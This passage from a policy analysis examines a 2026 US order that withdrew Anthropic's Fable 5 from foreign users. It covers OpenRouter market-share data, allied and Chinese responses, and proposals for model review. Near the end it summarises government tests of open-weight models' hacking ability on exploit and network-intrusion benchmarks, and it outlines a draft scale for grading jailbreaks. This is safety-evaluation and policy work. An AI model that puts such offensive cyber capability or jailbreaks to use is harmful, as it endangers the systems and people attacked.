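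Patience cites a survey that his firm, Futurum, published in March, which found that organisations used models from an average of 3.3 providers. His article does not give the number of respondents or the wording of the question. The survey took place before the order, so it cannot show how organisations responded. A firm may also use one provider for programming, another for customer service and a third for translation, and have no substitute for any of them. A better survey would ask whether a firm has moved its most important AI task to a second model within the past year, how long the move took, and whether the June suspension prompted it.

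The right fallback depends on how broad the next order is:

| Fallback | Order against one model | Order against one US developer | Order against all leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model from the same developer | Works | Fails | Fails |
| A model from another US developer | Works | Works | Fails |
| An open-weight model on a rented US host | Works | Works | Works unless the order also covers hosts |
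| An open-weight model on the firm's own machines | Works | Works | Works |

In June, the cheapest option was enough. Anthropic claimed that applying the same standard consistently would stop almost all new frontier models. Patience notes that if this is right, changing suppliers would not remove the risk.

Whether a fallback is worth paying for also depends on how quickly a firm could switch without one. Suppose an insurer loses $10,000 for each day its claims tool is down. It would need four days to choose and test a new model, but only half a day to switch to one it had already tested, so having a fallback ready saves $35,000 each time. If the fallback costs $7,000 a year to maintain, it is worth having as long as the insurer expects to lose its main model more than once every five years. Ordinary technical outages count too, so even a firm that thinks another government order unlikely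 may want a fallback.

### Anthropic's share of OpenRouter traffic

Evidence on competitors comes mainly from OpenRouter, a large gateway to AI models that publishes how many tokens (short words or pieces of words) each model handles. *Quantitative Analysis* used these data to argue that Anthropic lost customers during the suspension, mostly to GLM, a family of models from the Chinese developer Z.ai.

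The table gives OpenRouter's weekly figures, which cover prompts but not answers. The last column estimates the change in each developer's traffic from its share and OpenRouter's total. That total grew from about 24 trillion prompt tokens in the first week to 32 trillion in the last.

| Developer | 2–8 June | 9–15 June (Fable 5 released) | 23–29 June | Change in share from first week to last | Change in traffic |
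|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 22.1% | −6.8 points | +2% |
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.6% | −1.5 | +23% |
| Tencent | 13.6% | 13.2% | 10.6% | −3.0 | +4% |
| Xiaomi | 12.3% | 14.3% | 15.1% | +2.8 | +64% |
| MiniMax | 12.0% | 15.6% | 11.3% | −0.7 | +26% |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.3% | −3.2 | −7% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.5% | +1.1 | +76% |
| Z.ai's GLM, as published | 0% | 0% | 6.7% | +6.7 | New |

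*Quantitative Analysis* puts Anthropic's loss at 3.1 points, measured from the release week. But a launch attracts people who want to try the new model, and some of them would have left even without the order. Measured from the week before the launch, the loss is 1.5 points. Anthropic's traffic also grew by almost a quarter between those two weeks, while Google's fell and DeepSeek's hardly changed, so *Quantitative Analysis* is wrong to call Anthropic the only major company that missed out on the growth.

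Anthropic's share may have fallen by less than 1.5 points. The eight developers in the table account for 99.8% of traffic in the first week but only 95.2% in the last. OpenRouter carries models from many other developers, so the first week's figures probably omit some of them. Among these eight alone, Anthropic's share fell from 19.1% to 18.5%, or about 0.7 points.

### What GLM's rise consisted of

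Daily figures in *Quantitative Analysis* show that GLM already had some OpenRouter traffic in early June, when the older GLM-5.1 handled about 63 billion prompt tokens a day, or 1.8% of the total. The weekly table seems to leave this out and count only the new model, GLM-5.2, which handled about 300 billion tokens a day in late June, or 6.6% of the total. With both models included, GLM's share rose from about 1.8% to 7.2%.

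Z.ai had also held a similar share before. Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) put it at 6.0% of tokens in the four weeks to mid-April. OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026) listed another Z.ai model, GLM 5 Turbo, as the eighth most used around the start of April. These figures count answers as well as prompts, so they are not strictly comparable with those for June, but they suggest that GLM-5.2's gains mostly restored share that Z.ai had lost in the spring.

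The daily figures also help separate the effect of the order from that of the new model's arrival. Monday 15 June was the first working day without Fable 5. GLM's traffic that day was 50 billion tokens, about a fifth below normal, whereas a rush to GLM as a replacement should have raised it. Traffic jumped to 262 billion on Tuesday, when GLM-5.2 appeared on OpenRouter, and to 600 billion on Wednesday. Much of this traffic initially went to the older GLM-5.1, and *Quantitative Analysis* could not determine whether software had redirected the requests or people had chosen that model.

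The order may still have helped Z.ai. Fable 5's users might have considered GLM-5.1 too weak and moved as soon as a stronger model was available. But the timing rules out the possibility that the loss of Fable 5 was enough by itself to send customers to Z.ai.

### Did the order hand the market to Chinese developers?

*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes GLM-5.2 as the market's reply to the order and says that Z.ai released it the next day under a licence that lets anyone run it. *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (Willison, 2026) reports slightly different dates, with Z.ai giving the model to subscribers of its coding service on 13 June and publishing the weights on 16 June. NVIDIA's *GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the same date for the weights.

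The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 am Beijing time on 13 June. Nobody can build a 753-billion-parameter model in a day, so GLM-5.2 itself was not a response to the order. At most, Z.ai could have brought the release forward or changed how it advertised the model.

GLM-5.2 was also attractive for its performance and price. Willison reports that it led an independent ranking of open-weight models by a wide margin, scoring 51 against 44 for the next best. It came second to Fable 5 on a leaderboard for building websites. Most hosts charged $4.40 per million output tokens, compared with $25 for Opus 4.8 and $30 for GPT-5.5.

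The price difference is smaller per task than per token because GLM-5.2 writes so much. It used about 43,000 output tokens per task in the tests Willison cites, which would cost 19 cents. *Quantitative Analysis* gives 41,000 for Opus 4.8 and 16,000 for GPT-5.5, or about $1.03 and 48 cents. GLM-5.2 was less than half the price of GPT-5.5 per task, compared with about a seventh per token. That saving is still a good reason to switch, even without a government order.

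Chinese developers had also been gaining share for a long time. Codesota found that they went from 15% to 52% of OpenRouter's tokens in the year to mid-April. *OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share* (2026), by the programming-tool maker Dirac, reports that open-weight models rose from 40% of tokens in March to 60% by mid-June. Most of that rise must have come before the order.

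*Quantitative Analysis* shows no overall gain during the suspension for the five Chinese developers in its table. Their combined share of traffic was 66.8% in the week before Fable 5's release and 65.8% in the last week of June. GLM gained, while DeepSeek and Tencent together lost almost ten percentage points. Even if all the traffic missing from the table in the last week went to other Chinese developers, the gain for all Chinese developers combined would be less than four points.

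Other launches produced larger jumps in traffic without any American order. Xiaomi offered its MiMo-V2-Pro free from 18 March, and the model handled 4.4 trillion tokens in one week around the start of April, roughly twice GLM-5.2's prompt traffic two weeks after that model's release. Free use probably explains much of the difference, which also shows how strongly price affects traffic on OpenRouter.

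Graylin and Rosenwasser argue more broadly that when a government shows that access to a model can vanish overnight, foreign companies learn that relying on American AI is risky and look for alternatives. These data cannot refute that argument. Companies would act on the lesson when they sign their next contract or design their next system, perhaps a year or more later, so two weeks of gateway traffic would miss most of the effect.

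### Tokens are not revenue

A developer can process more tokens without earning much from them. Codesota estimated in April that Anthropic had 12.3% of OpenRouter's tokens but 46.3% of customer spending, because its average price was $7.95 per million tokens. Z.ai, which averaged $1.82, had 6.0% of the tokens and 5.2% of the spending. If those average prices held in late June, customers were spending roughly ten times as much on Anthropic's models as on Z.ai's GLM models. Asplund estimates that cheaper tokens reduced OpenRouter's own income per token by about 60% after March.

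Tokens are also an uneven measure of use. OpenRouter's *Data API* explains that each developer splits text into tokens differently, so token counts are not directly comparable between developers. A model that writes longer answers also uses more tokens for the same job.

OpenRouter covers only a small and unusual part of the market. According to a16z's *State of AI* (2025), it processed about 1 trillion tokens a day in late 2025, when OpenAI's API alone averaged 8.6 trillion. OpenRouter's data exclude private traffic, including requests from customers who don't allow anyone to keep their data, presumably including many banks and hospitals. People who use a gateway usually choose one so they can change models easily. If even they barely moved away from Anthropic, customers with direct contracts probably moved less.

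### Selling freedom from export controls

Some developers used the order to advertise alternatives, whether or not it created demand for them. Z.ai promises "no regional limits, technical access without borders" in *GLM 5.2 FP8*, its Hugging Face model card (the description that accompanies the weights). The passage does not mention Fable 5 or export controls, but customers reading it in mid-June would have understood the contrast.

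Graylin and Rosenwasser quote the Japanese developer Sakana AI describing Fugu Ultra as "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". According to *Quantitative Analysis*, Fugu is a fairly small model that coordinates other models. Its exposure to export controls therefore depends on which models it uses, because an order against an American model would also affect a Japanese product that sends work to it.

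Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model based on Alibaba's Qwen around the same time. Graylin and Rosenwasser interpret this as a third response to the order, meant to show customers how to keep control of their technology. But they quote nothing from the city about export controls, and the release may have been planned long before the order. American companies made similar offers. Palantir, a defence contractor, recommended open-weight models to customers around the world as a way to keep control of their technology.

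The promise is largely true for a company that runs the model on its own machines, but GLM-5.2's weights take up 1.5 terabytes, so most customers will rent it. Willison found nine hosts offering it on OpenRouter. An order against one host would leave eight, but an order against every American host could remove most of them. Customers who use Z.ai's own service depend on a Chinese company, and therefore on the Chinese government, for continued access.

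### Where shares stood by autumn

Fable 5's return did not reverse GLM's gains. *Yeltsin in the AI Aisle* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that in late July GLM-5.2 handled 495 billion tokens a day on OpenRouter and Opus 4.8 about 200 billion. This comparison understates Anthropic's usage, because it had released Opus 5 the week before and some customers had presumably moved to it. Asplund's summer figures put Z.ai at about 570 billion tokens a day, or 7% of the total, much the same as in late June.

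| Period in 2026 | Anthropic | Z.ai | What the share measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four weeks to mid-April | 12.3% | 6.0% | Tokens (Codesota) |
| 2–8 June | 19.1% | About 1.8% | Prompt tokens (*Quantitative Analysis*) |
| 23–29 June | 17.6% | About 7.2% | Prompt tokens (*Quantitative Analysis*) |
| Summer | No figure | About 7% | Tokens (Asplund) |
| Week of 2 November | 5.8% | 7.4% | Requests (OpenRouter) |

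The November figures, from a later edition of OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings*, count requests, so a request to summarise a whole software project counts the same as a one-line question. They appear to show a collapse in Anthropic's share, but its share of tokens could be much higher. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was the sixth most used model by tokens over a week in November, behind Z.ai's GLM 5.3 Flash in fourth place.

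DeepSeek led in November with 31.8% of requests, followed by OpenAI with 19.3% and Google with 13.6%. OpenAI's position fits poorly with the claim that government restrictions drove customers to Chinese models. In mid-September, the most used model on OpenRouter was GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the three models whose release the US government had delayed in June.

Shares also change a lot without government action. Z.ai's requests fell by 38% in the week of 2 November. If total requests stayed about the same, its share dropped from roughly 12% to 7.4%, nearly as large a change as GLM's rise in June. By November, Z.ai had replaced GLM-5.2 with GLM-5.3, which it announced on 14 August, according to SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2*. Five months of new models and price cuts make it impossible to isolate the order's effect in the autumn figures.

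### What a proper comparison could show

OpenRouter could make a difference-in-differences comparison from records it does not publish. It knows which accounts used Fable 5 between 9 and 12 June, and it could match them with accounts that spent similar amounts on similar work but never tried the model. The figures below are invented:

| | Tokens going to GLM, 2–8 June | Tokens going to GLM, 23–29 June | Change |
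|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts that used Fable 5 | 1% | 10% | +9 points |
| Matched accounts that did not | 1% | 7% | +6 points |

In this example, losing Fable 5 moved an extra 3% of its users' tokens to GLM. If those users account for a fifth of OpenRouter's traffic, that shift added 0.6 points to GLM's overall share. GLM's total rise would be 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.6 points, so losing Fable 5 would explain about a tenth of it.

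This comparison would miss any loss of trust that extended to customers who had never used Fable 5, because both groups would be affected. Comparing foreign accounts with American ones would help, since the order targeted foreigners and they had more reason to fear another one. If both groups followed the same trend before 12 June and foreign customers then moved to open-weight models faster than Americans, that would be fairly good evidence that the order damaged trust. OpenRouter should also compare the accounts' spending, as well as their token use.

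The return of Fable 5 offers a second test of why customers switched to GLM. Those who left only because they had lost the model should have come back in July, while those who preferred GLM's price should have stayed with GLM. The test would have to cover a short period because other releases could also have influenced customers. Anthropic released Sonnet 5 the day before Fable 5 returned, and OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to everyone eight days after Fable 5's return.

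## How foreign governments respond to dependence

Companies that lost access to Fable 5 could move to another model within hours, but governments also have to consider that the next order might cover every American model or come during a dispute with Washington. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman analysed this kind of exposure in "Weaponized Interdependence", a 2019 article in *International Security*.

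### States that control a hub

Farrell and Newman observe that global networks tend to concentrate in a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch the traffic that passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, or cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. Both have happened with SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorist money. In 2012, SWIFT disconnected sanctioned Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

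Woodward and Rogoyski argue that frontier AI now fits this pattern, although the hub is a handful of products and the cloud services that host them. They cite an index by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which found that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI. All fifty top-ranked models come from those two countries. The June order used the chokepoint effect. The panopticon effect is also possible, because a company that hosts a model can often read its customers' prompts. MacCarthy (2026) reports in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that Chinese authorities recently told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, citing flaws that allow US surveillance.

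Woodward and Rogoyski summarise the theory's prediction as "coercion invites exit, and repeated coercion accelerates it." Leaving should be easier for AI users than for banks, because a ministry can change its model without anyone else's cooperation, while a bank that leaves SWIFT loses contact with the banks that stay. Jamison (2026), in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, points out that popular models do benefit from scale, because their developers get more feedback and other companies build more software around them. That helps the leaders stay ahead, but customers who are content with a second-best model can still switch.

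A government that gives up American models can pay to develop its own or switch to other foreign models. Most of those are Chinese, and using them would leave it dependent on China instead.

### What allies said and what they paid for

Woodward and Rogoyski think the scramble for alternatives after June matched the theory. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, collects other statements from across French politics. Jordan Bardella urged support for the French developer Mistral, Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity, and Jean-Luc Mélenchon spoke of a digital colony of the United States. Several of these politicians may run for president, so they had reasons to sound alarmed whatever they planned to do.

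The European Commission said that the order showed Europe's need for technological sovereignty. Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026) reported that it also warned against discriminatory controls. The Korea Times' *Anthropic cuts access to AI models over US 'national security' order* (2026) reported that the Commission had unveiled measures that same month to reduce dependence on America and Asia for key technologies. The Commission must have drafted those measures before the order, because the Korea Times article appeared within two days of it.

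The EU's next steps look more like managing its dependence than ending it. In July, the Commission proposed a plan for AI and cybersecurity (Euronews, *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models*, 2026). By September, the EU had obtained access to Anthropic's most powerful model (Euronews, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later*, 2026). This is sensible if European defenders need the model, but it moves the EU further from independence. In November, industry leaders were still pressing the EU to act (Euronews, *Europe’s AI leaders warn the window to compete is closing*, 2026), and an EU envoy said Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up (Euronews, *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China*, 2026).

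The large budgets mostly date from before the order:

- **EU:** The InvestAI programme, announced in February 2025, aims to raise €200 billion and build four or five sites with about 100,000 AI chips each.
- **Britain:** The government launched a £500 million investment phase of its Sovereign AI Unit in April 2026. A £1.1 billion hardware plan followed in June, including £750 million for a supercomputer due in 2030.
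- **Japan:** Together with the United Arab Emirates, it already accounted for more than two-thirds of the disclosed investment in the April index.
- **India:** The government supports Sarvam, a family of models trained on Indian languages, and the Emirates are financing a supercomputer there with American chips.
- **South Korea:** In August 2025 the government chose five groups, one of them led by SK Telecom, to develop national models.

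These programmes show that governments worried about dependence before June 2026. It is still unclear whether the order changed a budget, a contract or a law in France, Japan, South Korea or India. Good evidence of a change would be spending above the level planned before June, or a public contract that newly requires a local fallback. Six months is a short time to look for either, since many governments plan their budgets a year ahead.

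More spending would not necessarily make countries more independent. About 70% of the national projects in the index involve a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. A country that builds its own data centre to avoid relying on American cloud companies usually fills it with American chips. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI since 2024, but it accepted US export conditions and limits on cooperation with China in return for American chips.

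James Lewis, writing for the think tank CEPA, expects customers who distrust Washington to turn to China, because they will not turn to Europe. The usage data from June don't yet support his prediction. GLM-5.2 gained customers, but its price and release date explain much of that, and the leading Chinese developers as a group did not.

### Was the order aimed at allies?

Within hours of the order, European politicians were calling it a "kill switch". Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, thinks they misread it. US officials reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models for everyone, including Americans, and seemed satisfied when that happened. A government that wanted to hurt Europe would be unlikely to start by cutting off its own citizens.

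According to Christakis, the order singled out foreigners because export control was the only tool available. Among the alternatives, the emergency-powers statute requires the president to declare an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, which fits poorly with an American using an American model. The Defense Production Act is better suited to making companies produce things than to making them stop. No agency can recall AI software the way the Food and Drug Administration handles medicines.

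Christakis still criticises the order for sorting people by nationality instead of by threat, which meant it applied to a French engineer defending a hospital's network but not to an American criminal. He also objects to the secrecy and the lack of notice to allies. But he notes that European authorities would also have come under pressure to act if they had received a similar credible warning.

His case is persuasive for the first two weeks but weaker from 26 June, when the Commerce Department let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5 again while foreign partners still waited. The department may have started with the organisations it could check fastest, so this doesn't prove hostility. But it shows that access can be restored selectively, which gives Washington bargaining power even if nobody planned it.

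For an allied defence ministry, the motive behind the order matters mainly because it affects how likely another one is. Christakis's account implies that the risk comes from security scares, while a trade dispute could be enough to prompt another order if the critics are right. A hospital that loses its model needs the same fallback in either case.

### Encryption and satellite navigation

In the 1990s, the United States treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, but let Americans use it freely. The controls failed. Researchers published the methods, programmers shared the code, and companies complained about lost sales. By 2000, the government had lifted most of the restrictions.

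The encryption precedent fits open-weight models fairly well but hosted ones badly. Anyone with a copy of an encryption program could run it on an office computer, and it stayed useful for years, whereas foreign users of Fable 5 had no copy of the model. Woodward and Rogoyski reply that even where controls eventually fail, a country suffers while it is locked out, and frontier AI changes a great deal over those months or years.

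Satellite navigation is closer to a hosted model because users depend on a signal that someone else controls. For years, the United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal of its Global Positioning System (GPS). It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe and China developed their own systems, Galileo and BeiDou, and Russia restored its older system, GLONASS. Woodward and Rogoyski put the total cost in the tens of billions of dollars.

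They conclude that the possibility of denial was enough to make others build alternatives. This is probably too strong, since Europe also wanted a civilian system and work for its space industry, and Russia and China had their own military reasons. But the case does show that reassurance has limits. European governments approved Galileo's development in 2002, two years after the Americans had stopped degrading the GPS signal, and it offered its first services in December 2016. If allies respond to the June order at that pace, almost nothing would be visible yet.

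| | Encryption in the 1990s | Satellite navigation | Hosted frontier model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What an outsider needs | Published methods and an ordinary computer | Its own satellites | Billions of dollars of chips, and rare expertise | The files and a small cluster of chips |
| How long a substitute stays competitive | Years | Years | Perhaps a year | Perhaps a year |
| How the controlling state can deny it | It cannot recall copies | It can deny the signal in a crisis | It can order a withdrawal within hours | It cannot recall copies, but can withhold the next version |

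The biggest difference is that the task of a navigation system is fixed. Once Galileo could locate a ship accurately, Europe did not have to rebuild it every year to keep up. By contrast, the cost of training the leading AI models has grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, according to estimates by the research group Epoch AI cited by Woodward and Rogoyski. If a training run costs $1 billion in 2027 and that growth continues, the equivalent run in 2030 will cost about $14 billion.

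Better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance roughly every eight months. After three years, a developer would need only about a twenty-third of the original computing power to match the same model. A determined state can therefore afford to follow the leaders at a distance, but closing the gap costs more every year.

### How good is the open-weight substitute?

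A state that cannot afford to train a leading model can download one if its weights are public. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, then the largest open-weight candidate. Its developer, Moonshot, later published the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

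ExploitBench tests how far a model can get towards a working attack on each of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, the previous open-weight leader. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The strongest models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

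The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the leading US models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it six and seven times. Because ten attempts is a small sample, Kimi K3's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

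The network also had no active defenders, and setting off alarms did not count against a model. The results therefore provide little evidence about attacks on a well-guarded bank, but they suggest that an open-weight model can now break into a small, poorly protected company once it has a foothold in the network.

For a government choosing a fallback, the gap may be smaller than these figures suggest, because the testers switched off the US models' safeguards to measure their full ability, and most customers get those models with the safeguards on. A foreign security team without approved access to a model like Mythos 5 might find Kimi K3 more useful for some tasks than a stronger model that refuses to do them. Much defensive work, such as sorting through logs or deciding which flaws to patch first, does not need the best model.

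The same openness helps attackers. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks during the tests. Cutting off access to an American model can therefore leave an ally's defenders with the weaker tool, while criminals can still use any model they choose.

The July results also cover only one point in time, and both sides have released newer models since. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that AISI, in a separate analysis of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, found the gap between open and closed models shrinking during 2026. But the gap has widened before, and its future size depends partly on whether Chinese companies keep publishing their best models.

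### China's draft export controls

Beijing began discussing restrictions soon after the American order. Officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to talk about limiting overseas access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026).

On 16 October, two ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of exports that are banned or need permission. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, quoted analysts who described the change as a routine update. The commerce ministry said the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse, including by systems that write malicious software on their own (AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026)).

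The draft is almost the reverse of the June order, in which Washington cut off the use of a running model. Beijing would let foreigners use Chinese models through APIs, websites and apps, but would control the transfer of the underlying technology, including its installation on servers abroad. A foreign ministry could keep using DeepSeek's online service, but might have trouble getting the company's next model to run on its own machines. That would steer foreign users towards remote access, which is the kind a government can most easily withdraw.

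*DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports thresholds given by a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. The rules would cover a large model if it took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, has more than 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the global top ten for capability. They would not apply to weights already in the public domain, so existing copies would be unaffected, but a successor to Kimi K3 of the same size (2.8 trillion parameters) might need permission.

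Developers can check in advance whether a model meets the first two thresholds, but the third depends on how good other companies' models are. The draft would also ban exports of large models trained on what China calls "core data", and restrict exports of any model trained on "important data", whatever its size.

Beijing has so far not blocked exports of open-source AI models. The draft would simplify licensing for them, and registration for certain transfers began on the day of the announcement. DeepSeek and MiniMax have completed registration and may release models openly and license them abroad, according to the same account. Catherine Thorbecke argues in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing is showing it could stop these exports without doing so now. Public comments closed on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have issued final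 rules since.

Before the draft appeared, Hogue-Spears predicted in *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built* that China would extend its 2023 system for registering public AI services. China used the export list instead, though registration plays a similar role. He expected open weights to be the hardest decision, because nobody can recall them and they are China's most successful way of spreading its technology abroad. The exemptions for open-source releases are consistent with his expectation.

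American officials have also considered limiting the use of Chinese open-weight models, and MacCarthy reports that the State Department told embassies to publicise the models' dangers. He doubts that other countries will give up Chinese models after seeing American ones become unavailable overnight. American companies are divided. Microsoft, NVIDIA and Meta signed a statement in July defending open weights, but Woodward and Rogoyski report that OpenAI and Anthropic argued against Chinese open-weight models.

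### What a middle-sized state can afford

Woodward and Rogoyski separate the ability to train a leading model from the ability to run a good one. Their estimates, which they describe as rough orders of magnitude, put the two far apart:

| Kind of independence | Approximate cost | Affordable for a middle-sized state? |
|---|---|---|
| Running open-weight or licensed models on domestic machines | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Yes |
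| Adapting an open model to a national language | Under $10 million per model | Yes |
| Testing models and training people to operate them | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Yes |
| Legal control over data and the right to audit AI systems | Modest, mostly legal work | Yes |
| Training frontier models and keeping up | Billions of dollars, rising each year | No |

A simple calculation supports the first row. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3–5 billion, or $30,000–50,000 per chip including the surrounding infrastructure. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips to run Kimi K3, which would cost roughly $2–3 million at that price. A state with $100 million could therefore buy 30 to 50 such installations, before paying for electricity and staff. The number of people each could serve depends on the work, but the capacity should be enough to keep the most important government services running.

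This computing capacity only helps if the model weights are already stored locally. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep their own copies, because a download site or foreign host can become unavailable as suddenly as an API. The chips will probably still come from an American company. A ban on new chips would stop the country from expanding its capacity, but installed chips would normally keep working, unlike a hosted model after access is withdrawn.

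Europe would find it harder to train its own frontier models. Britain's Isambard-AI, one of Europe's better public supercomputers for AI, draws about 5 megawatts, while a leading training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. The EU's planned sites would have 100,000 chips each, compared with about 550,000 at Colossus 2, which belongs to SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok. European industry also pays about twice as much for electricity as American industry. Pooling money would help, but a joint European model would still have to be replaced every year or so to keep up.

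A country cannot guarantee its access to the best American models by building more computing capacity at home. Woodward and Rogoyski think access is now chiefly a diplomatic problem for a country like Britain, and they suggest that dependent states use what leverage they have. The Netherlands, for instance, is home to ASML, whose machines every maker of advanced chips needs. But withholding chipmaking equipment would take months or years to affect an American AI company, while the US government can have a model withdrawn in an evening.

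## Proposals for a standing procedure, tested against the record

When the Commerce Department cut off Fable 5, other parts of the government were already designing a procedure for reviewing new models. President Trump had asked for one ten days earlier, on 2 June 2026, in the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026).

### The executive order of 2 June

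The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set up a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director would designate any model above a certain threshold a "covered frontier model". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give officials access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government could choose together. A May draft had allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

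The framework was not due until 1 August. A full 30-day review of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would have had to begin on 10 May, three weeks before the president signed the order.

Even a finished framework would not have bound the Commerce Department, because the executive order leaves agencies' other legal powers untouched and gives companies no rights they can enforce in court. R Street, a free-market think tank, calls the June letter the mandatory preclearance regime that the order had disclaimed. But the disclaimer only stops officials from treating that part of the order as authority for compulsory licensing. They could still rely on other laws, and they used export law.

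Officials have since followed the framework's outline, though it has become less voluntary. The limited preview of GPT-5.6 looked much like the process in the order, and Kessler's warning in July gave companies a reason not to skip it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Nothing in the June order would let officials compel this, so the deadline must rest on some other authority or on companies' reluctance to refuse. Hashim and colleagues regard the administration's current approach as effectively a licensing system. Outsiders cannot check whether it treats developers alike, because the benchmark is classified.

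### Four views of government power

The main argument for keeping fast, discretionary powers is that nobody can list in advance every way a model might become dangerous. A rule written for jailbreaks would not help if somebody stole the weights, and publishing the evidence for an order could teach attackers the method. A mistaken suspension can also be reversed, and it may do little harm if users have a good substitute, as most programmers who used Fable 5 apparently did. Such powers have some support in Congress, where Senator John Kennedy planned to introduce a "kill switch" bill in September, according to Stanciuc's *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026).

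This argument is persuasive for the first hours of an emergency but much weaker for the weeks that follow, when officials have time to write down what they found. A trigger fixed in advance can work just as quickly. R Street also warns that once a power has been used this way, every future administration can use it against any company it finds inconvenient.

Others want Congress to create an explicit power to block dangerous models, backed by outside testing. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that Amodei called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party" on 10 June, two days before his company received the letter. He was therefore not simply reacting to the order. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three.

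Rozenshtein's doubts about whether export law covers a running model also support a new statute. In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, Froman expects that without one the government will keep relying on "ad hoc legal contortions" such as export controls and supply-chain designations. The courts may not allow that for long. In February, the Supreme Court struck down tariffs that the administration had imposed under emergency powers. Legion LegalTech's lawsuit invokes the doctrine central to that ruling, under which an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide questions of great importance.

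In a letter to the Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations go beyond outside testing and ask the government to set binding safety standards (ARI, 2026). They argue that under voluntary transparency, companies disclose only what they choose to.

Opponents of model licensing would rather punish harmful uses. The same request can help a hospital repair its software or help a thief break into it, and a law against break-ins, unlike a ban on the model, penalizes only the thief. Laws on use also apply to people who run open-weight models, which no licensing authority can recall. The executive order partly follows this approach by directing the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

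R Street argues against shutting down models over any flaw, because all software has flaws that need patching and customers will not rely on American models if any flaw can lead to a shutdown. Punishing misuse instead has limits, because prosecutors act after the harm and can rarely reach a foreign intelligence officer. It therefore works best against moderate harms by people the police can find, and worst against the rare disasters that most worry supporters of model-level controls.

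Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, is more concerned with the choice of remedies. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), he argues that the government had no proportionate option in June because nobody had designed one. He would give a statutory agency a range of remedies, most of them milder than a ban. The agency would then need a way to tell minor findings from serious ones.

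### How the jailbreak severity scale works

Anthropic published an early draft of such a scale after Fable 5 returned, having worked on it with its Glasswing partners. It grades a jailbreak on four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, including other public models.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
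- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and prompting skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

An assessor scores capability gain first. If the score is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets the lowest level, CJS-0, or "informational". Otherwise, the assessor adds the four scores and converts the total into a provisional level: low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). The assessor may then raise the level but not lower it, for example because the developer has no quick fix or because the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with others.

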